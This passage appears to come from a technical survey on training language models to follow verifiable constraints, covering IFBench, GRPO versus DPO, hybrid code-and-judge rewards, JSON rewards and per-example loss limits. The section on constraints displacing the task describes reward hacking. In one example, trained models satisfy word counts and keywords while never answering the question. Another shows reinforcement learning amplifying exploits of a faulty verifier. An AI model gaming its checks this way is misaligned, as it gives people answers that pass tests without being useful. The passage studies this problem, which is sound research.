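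A model rewarded for following certain constraints may learn those without getting better at others. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces the IFBench benchmark to test this. IFBench has 58 types of constraint that code can check and that are not in IFEval, such as writing two statements for every question or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The types fall into seven groups: counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying and custom tasks. The researchers added the constraints to 300 prompts based on unpublished requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

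Models did far worse on IFBench's constraints than on IFEval's. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval in 2025, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. IFBench's constraints are also inherently harder, which must explain part of the gap.

For training, they wrote another 29 constraint types, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They added these constraints to requests from the Tülu 3 SFT data, which gave 60,000 to 100,000 prompts for most experiments. They then trained with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model at successive stages, and a Qwen model that went straight from pretraining to this reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judging model prefers a model's answers over a reference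 model's.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 72.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| Then DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Then the original RLVR (the released Tülu 3) | 82.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| SFT and DPO, then the new RLVR | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new RLVR only | 87.8% | 53.7% | 1.1% |

The paper's introduction gives the last two IFBench scores as 45.9% and 54.7%, but its tables repeatedly give 44.6% and 53.7%. In the tables, 45.9% is the score of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the introduction probably contains a copying error and the lower figures are safer to use.

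The Tülu model improved most on the types of constraint it had handled worst. Its score on word constraints, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Its score on sentence constraints rose from 13.3% to 36.7%, while its counting score rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

Some of the test constraints were not new to the trained models. Both IFTrain and IFBench include a constraint that requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Another constraint requires a palindrome in IFTrain and at least ten in IFBench. The test has 58 constraint types, so a few overlaps can't explain a gain of 19 points, but they make IFBench slightly easier than its description suggests.

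IFBench is still in use. The independent tester Artificial Analysis added it to its overall index of model ability in 2025, according to Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists it among the company's tests. Its constraints remain difficult for models from 2026 in longer conversations, as the ComplexIF results described earlier show.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

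Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO and GRPO directly. For the DPO pairs, they collected answers from five other models and matched an answer that met every constraint with another that broke at least one. This gave 31,751 prompts, which they then used for GRPO with the same verifiers.

| Starting model | Method | IFEval, strict | IFBench, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu after SFT | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
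| Tülu after SFT | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| Tülu after SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| Tülu after SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO leads DPO by about 9 or 10 points on IFEval, but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench. Those smaller leads amount to about ten and four of the 300 prompts and could easily be due to chance. The experiment also changes more than the algorithm, because the DPO pairs came from other models while GRPO scored the model's own answers.

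Building preference pairs also leaves the hardest combinations of constraints out of the data, because a prompt that no model solves gives no pair. The five models fully met the constraints on only 6% to 26% of the prompts, and mostly on the same easy ones. Over half of the fully correct cases had a single constraint, and 2% had five. Rejection sampling for SFT loses the hardest combinations in the same way. GRPO can use a prompt that no model fully solves whenever one of the model's own answers does better than the rest.

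That may matter more than the choice of algorithm. In this comparison, the Tülu model scored 30.6% on IFBench after training with GRPO, but the final version of the same model scored 44.6%. Pyatkin and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the comparison used only prompts that at least one other model had fully solved.

### How the choice of constraints affects learning

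Several ablations, which change one part of the training at a time, bear directly on how to build a dataset.

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts never combine more than three and IFBench prompts never more than two. Training on harder combinations apparently helps with easier ones.

Each training run used all of IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's types. The IFEval score was highest with all 25. The IFBench score depended much less on the number of IFEval types, though a larger and more varied set still helped.

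Models consistently scored lower when the training and test prompts used separate ranges of values than when they used the same range. In one version with separate ranges, the training prompts limited answers to between 20 and 40 sentences and the test prompts to between 1 and 20. Training on a range that covered the test range and extended beyond it worked as well as training on the same range, and often better. A developer who expects limits of 50 to 500 words should therefore probably train on something like 20 to 1,000.

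Leaving all length constraints or all keyword constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out changes of case or the detectable formats (such as titles and bullet points) hardly mattered, with the model still scoring about 90%. The model can evidently learn some skills from examples of other constraints, but it needs specific examples to learn to count words and place keywords.

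Models that began reinforcement learning straight after pretraining did slightly worse on IFEval than models with earlier instruction training, but better on IFBench. In the Llama 3.1 family, models without the earlier training scored 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench, compared with 92.2% and 44.6% for models with it. The models without it also used a template that made them reason before answering, so the reasoning may have caused the difference instead.

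In the multi-turn version of IFBench, the conversation already contains an answer that ignores the constraint, and the user asks for a rewrite that meets it. After training on single prompts only, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied on 45.9% of single prompts and 71.7% of rewrites. Correcting an existing text therefore seems much easier than meeting the constraint at the first attempt. Training on a mixture of single prompts and conversations raised the scores to 54.8% and 72.9%.

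### When the constraint displaces the task

The reinforcement learning that brought the Tülu model to 92.2% on IFEval also lowered its AlpacaEval score from 33.5% to 21.3%. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points, so the model had kept most of its ability but was giving less useful answers.

Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. A readable recipe needs to repeat words such as "the" and "add". Many models write the recipe but break the constraint, while models trained with these rewards tend to follow the constraint and write a worse recipe. When GPT-4.1 judged how well answers fulfilled the request with the constraint removed, it rated answers from before the reinforcement learning higher, although they met fewer constraints.

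In one extreme case, the user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit, and requires at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The model's response repeats the keywords in bold and never mentions flowers. Such a text can still satisfy each of those constraints.

SFT does not amplify exploits of a faulty verifier the way reinforcement learning does. If 1% of the training answers exploit a fault in the verifier, SFT teaches the model to exploit it about 1% of the time. Under reinforcement learning, an exploit that earns full reward becomes more common with each update. For instance, the invoice verifier shown earlier accepts an answer with two totals. Such answers would rarely appear in the data being filtered for SFT, but if the model produced one during reinforcement learning, the reward would make it produce more.

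As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues add a second score from a *reward model*, a model that rates the general quality of an answer. If $V$ is the verifier's reward and $S$ is the quality rating, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7, \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average rating. With a single constraint worth one point, a good recipe that meets the constraint scores 2, a list of keywords that meets it scores 0.5, and an excellent recipe that breaks it by repeating one word scores 0. The keyword list still scores higher than the excellent recipe with one fault, but no longer as high as the good recipe that meets the constraint.

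With this reward, the model scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval, close to the original 33.5%, and 86.1% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench, where the model scored only 30% and lost most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. The score added to the reward may not explain the whole drop, because the two runs also differed in batch size and in the number of answers per prompt. The researchers leave the search for a better combination to future work.

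### Rewards for constraints that need judgement

Code can't judge whether an email sounds friendly. VerIF, the method for which Peng and colleagues built the VerInstruct dataset, therefore scores answers with both code and a language model. Code checks the constraints on length, format and keywords and gives 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scores the other constraints, such as style and content, the same way. The reward is the average of the two scores.

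This training raised the strict prompt-level accuracy of Tülu 3 after SFT on IFEval from 68.4% to 84.5%. The released Tülu 3, which had gone through DPO on about 271,000 pairs and its own RLVR, scored 79.7% on the same measure. The gains extended to instructions in system prompts and to conversations in several languages, although the training data contained only single English prompts.

Peng and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the verifier missing. CFBench, in the last column, covers a wide range of constraints, including many that need judgement.

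| Verifier during training | IFEval, strict | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4% | 63% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 84.5% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B for judgement only, no code | 76.2% | 73% |
| Code only | 74.7% | 59% |
| Code and Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason first | 76.9% | 71% |

When the reward came only from code checks, the CFBench score fell below its starting point. About 78% of the constraints in the training data need judgement, and this reward did not cover any of them. A developer who rewards only what is easy to check may get the same result.

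The judge, QwQ-32B, ran on eight graphics processors and took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of the training time. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, on 130,000 of QwQ's verdicts. It needed one processor and 120 seconds per batch. The model trained with the smaller judge scored 80.0% on IFEval, lower than with QwQ but well above its starting score.

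Peng and colleagues report that this training left general abilities intact and raised the AlpacaEval score from 7.9% to 22.0%. The score fell in the IFBench study, where Pyatkin and colleagues started with a model that DPO had already brought to 33.5%. Their model ended at 21.3%, close to the 22.0% in Peng's study, though the match is only approximate because the two teams' AlpacaEval figures for the same models differ by a few points. Rewards for constraints seem to improve a model that has had no preference training and to undo some of that training in one that has.

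#### Constraints in scientific answers

Rewards do less when the model rarely meets the constraints to begin with. In *SciIF*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected university-level science problems whose constraints concern the reasoning, such as stating assumptions, checking units or testing a boundary case. The answer has to contain explicit evidence for each constraint. Rules check this where possible, and otherwise two judging models must agree. Even the best leading model met all the constraints on fewer than 30% of problems, though the strongest ones got more than 80% of the answers right.

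The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 910 problems, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded such evidence.

| Stage | All constraints met | Answer correct | IFEval, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.1% | 24.3% | 80.4% |
| SFT | 3.1% | 30.2% | 81.7% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 31.7% | 83.2% |

SFT mostly improved the answers, and reinforcement learning mostly improved compliance. Of 334 test problems, the model fully complied on about 7 before training, 10 after SFT and 23 after reinforcement learning. These counts are small, and the increase from 7 to 10 could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning also gave the model more training, so a longer SFT run would be a useful control.

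Su and colleagues also found that SFT on narrow data can weaken a model's performance on other tasks. When they fine-tuned the same model on IFEval data instead of their own problems, its average score on three science subjects fell from 63.3% to 47.0%.

### Rewards for JSON and documents

JSON suits rewards well because code can check most of it. In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON with fixed fields. Their reward has five parts: whether the answer parses, whether it has the required keys, whether it uses the preferred formatting, how closely its content matches the reference, and whether its length is acceptable. The first two parts have the most weight.

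| Method | Structural accuracy | Valid JSON | Content score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 65.4% | 72.1% | 80.0% | 90.8 |
| DPO | 82.5% | 88.4% | 82.0% | 90.2 |
| GRPO | 89.7% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 90.6 |
| Constrained decoding | 99.8% | 100% | 79.5% | 15.2 |

For DPO, the preferred answer in each pair was valid, and the rejected one had a syntax error or lacked a key. GRPO did even better, but about one in ten of its answers still had the wrong structure, compared with one in 500 with constrained decoding. Constrained decoding was slower, though, with the software used here.

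The ablations show how closely a model follows the specifics of its reward. Removing the part of the reward for valid JSON lowered validity from 92.1% to 68.3%. When the part for required keys was removed, 90.5% of the answers still parsed, but structural accuracy fell to 45.6%.

The formatting part gives a bonus for putting the JSON in a Markdown code block. The instruction for the invoice program is to return only JSON, so that bonus would teach the model to break it. A parser also rejects JSON inside a code block, so the scoring software presumably strips the Markdown before testing validity. A developer who copies a reward function from another project should run it on a few correct answers first.

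The SFT baseline looks weak. Brach and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model that returned valid JSON far more often, and it did so on varied web pages instead of one kind of recipe. Better SFT data might therefore close much of the gap. Hu and Wu also warn that their model may need retraining for an entirely new schema.

Studies of document parsing, which turns PDF files into structured text, find a different split between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Dissecting Post-Training* concludes that SFT mainly teaches layout and syntax, such as the form of a table, while reinforcement learning improves the contents of the cells. This fits the earlier extraction results, where SFT improved the structure much more than the values. *Dissecting Post-Training* also found that SFT made hardly any difference overall when converting PDFs to Markdown. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), by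 contrast, records large gains from SFT and little further gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the smaller model's score on one parsing benchmark from 85.5 to 86.0. Reinforcement learning did restore the general image understanding that SFT had reduced. How much each method contributes evidently depends on the starting model and the data.

### Limits on every training example

Ordinary SFT minimises the average loss, which can be low even when the loss on a few examples is high. Suppose a developer wants the loss on the correct answer to stay below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of at least 61%. If three easy invoices each have a loss of 0.1 and a difficult one has a loss of 1.5, the average is 0.45. That average is within the limit, but the model gives the correct answer to the difficult invoice only 22% of the time.

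Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, apply the limit to each example. If $\ell_0$ is the loss to minimise on average and $\ell$ is the quantity to limit, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_0(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(x_i) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i .$$

These limits are bounds on the probabilities the model assigns, not constraints written in a prompt. In the refusal experiment, for example, the model must assign a refusal at least a certain probability on every harmful request and at most a certain probability on every harmless one. Within those limits, it should stay as close as possible to a helpful reference model.

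To solve this, each example gets its own weight $\lambda_i$, called a multiplier, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\ell_0(x_i) + \lambda_i\big(\ell(x_i) - \varepsilon\big)\Big] .$$

After a few ordinary training steps, the software raises $\lambda_i$ for every example that exceeds its limit and lowers it, to a minimum of zero, for every example within its limit. The multiplier therefore grows for the difficult invoice and falls to zero for the easy ones. With a limit on the average, all examples share a single multiplier. Hounie and colleagues also add a squared penalty for violations, because the version without it has weaker guarantees for neural networks and did worse in their tests.

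Some examples can't meet the limit, perhaps because their labels are wrong, and forcing the model to fit them could spoil its behaviour elsewhere. A relaxed version therefore lets each example exceed the limit by an amount $u_i$, so that $\ell(x_i) \le \varepsilon + u_i$, and adds a penalty of $\beta$ times the average of $u_i^2$. Squaring penalises one large exception more than several small ones with the same total. A higher $\beta$ keeps the limits stricter but gives less weight to the main objective. The $u_i$ don't have to be chosen separately, because keeping the multipliers small has the same effect.

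The experiments cover refusals, decisions about whether to call an external tool, and passage ranking in search. The table gives the limited quantity, averaged over the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
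| Refusals | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

On the ranking task, a stricter average limit or a larger fixed penalty did not remove the worst violations. With per-example limits, the main objective improved in ranking and refusals and was about the same for tool calls.

In the refusal experiment, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters refused every harmful request in one test set, but its AlpacaEval result dropped by 5%. Other methods lost 9% to match that refusal rate. On another set, a classifier rated 96% of the answers harmless. The relaxed version stayed closer to the helpful model, but the share of harmless answers fell to 77%, and to 60% with a lower $\beta$, which is a drawback where every violation matters.

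Nobody seems to have tried per-example limits on format constraints, though they would suit short answers. As shown earlier, a total loss of 0.1 on a short answer guarantees at least 90% compliance, so meeting a limit of 0.1 on every invoice example would guarantee that rate for each training prompt, not just on average. The limits apply only to training prompts. The improvement carried over to test examples in the experiments, but no theorem guarantees that it will. The experiments also used small models, and a model large enough to memorise its training invoices could meet every limit without learning the rule.

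### Sampling several answers and keeping one that passes

A developer can also apply the verifier when the model is in use. The program requests several answers and returns one that passes, so it benefits from the variation between answers that makes a single answer unreliable. Developers use the same method, rejection sampling, to build SFT datasets.

Dong and colleagues, who built IFEval++, tested this on their groups of ten cousin prompts. They sampled up to $n$ answers to each prompt at temperature 1 and counted a group as a success if every prompt had at least one compliant answer. With a single greedy answer, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 52.5% of groups and Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model, on 71.0%. With three samples, Qwen3-4B passed Llama's single-answer score. They found repeated sampling more effective than the other remedies they tried, including fine-tuning on cousin prompts. The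 gains levelled off at about 12 samples, presumably because the model almost never complies with the remaining prompts.

More reasoning before a single answer also helped in most cases, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

A program can generate answers one at a time and stop at the first one that passes. A model that complies 80% of the time then needs 1.25 answers on average, and one that complies 20% of the time needs five. The program should have a maximum number of attempts, after which it sends the invoice to a clerk.

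The experiment assumes an ideal verifier, because the same code chose and scored the answers. In practice, a program first has to work out which constraints a prompt contains. Dong and colleagues suggest using a language model for this and code for the checks. They warn that the approach may be hard to extend to tasks without a suitable verifier.

Where no verifier exists, predicting failures is a poor substitute. Dong and colleagues tried to predict which prompts two Qwen models would get wrong. Asking the models how confident they were worked little better than guessing. Given one prompt the model would follow and one it would not, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations ranked the first higher about 76% of the time. Such a classifier might help decide which answers a person should check, but it can't select a correct one.

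Retrying also doesn't fix faults that the verifier can't detect. Suppose 20% of a model's invoice answers have the wrong format and, independently, 30% contain an invented due date. If the verifier checks only the format, the program will eventually return well-formed JSON for nearly every invoice, but 30% of the due dates will still be invented.
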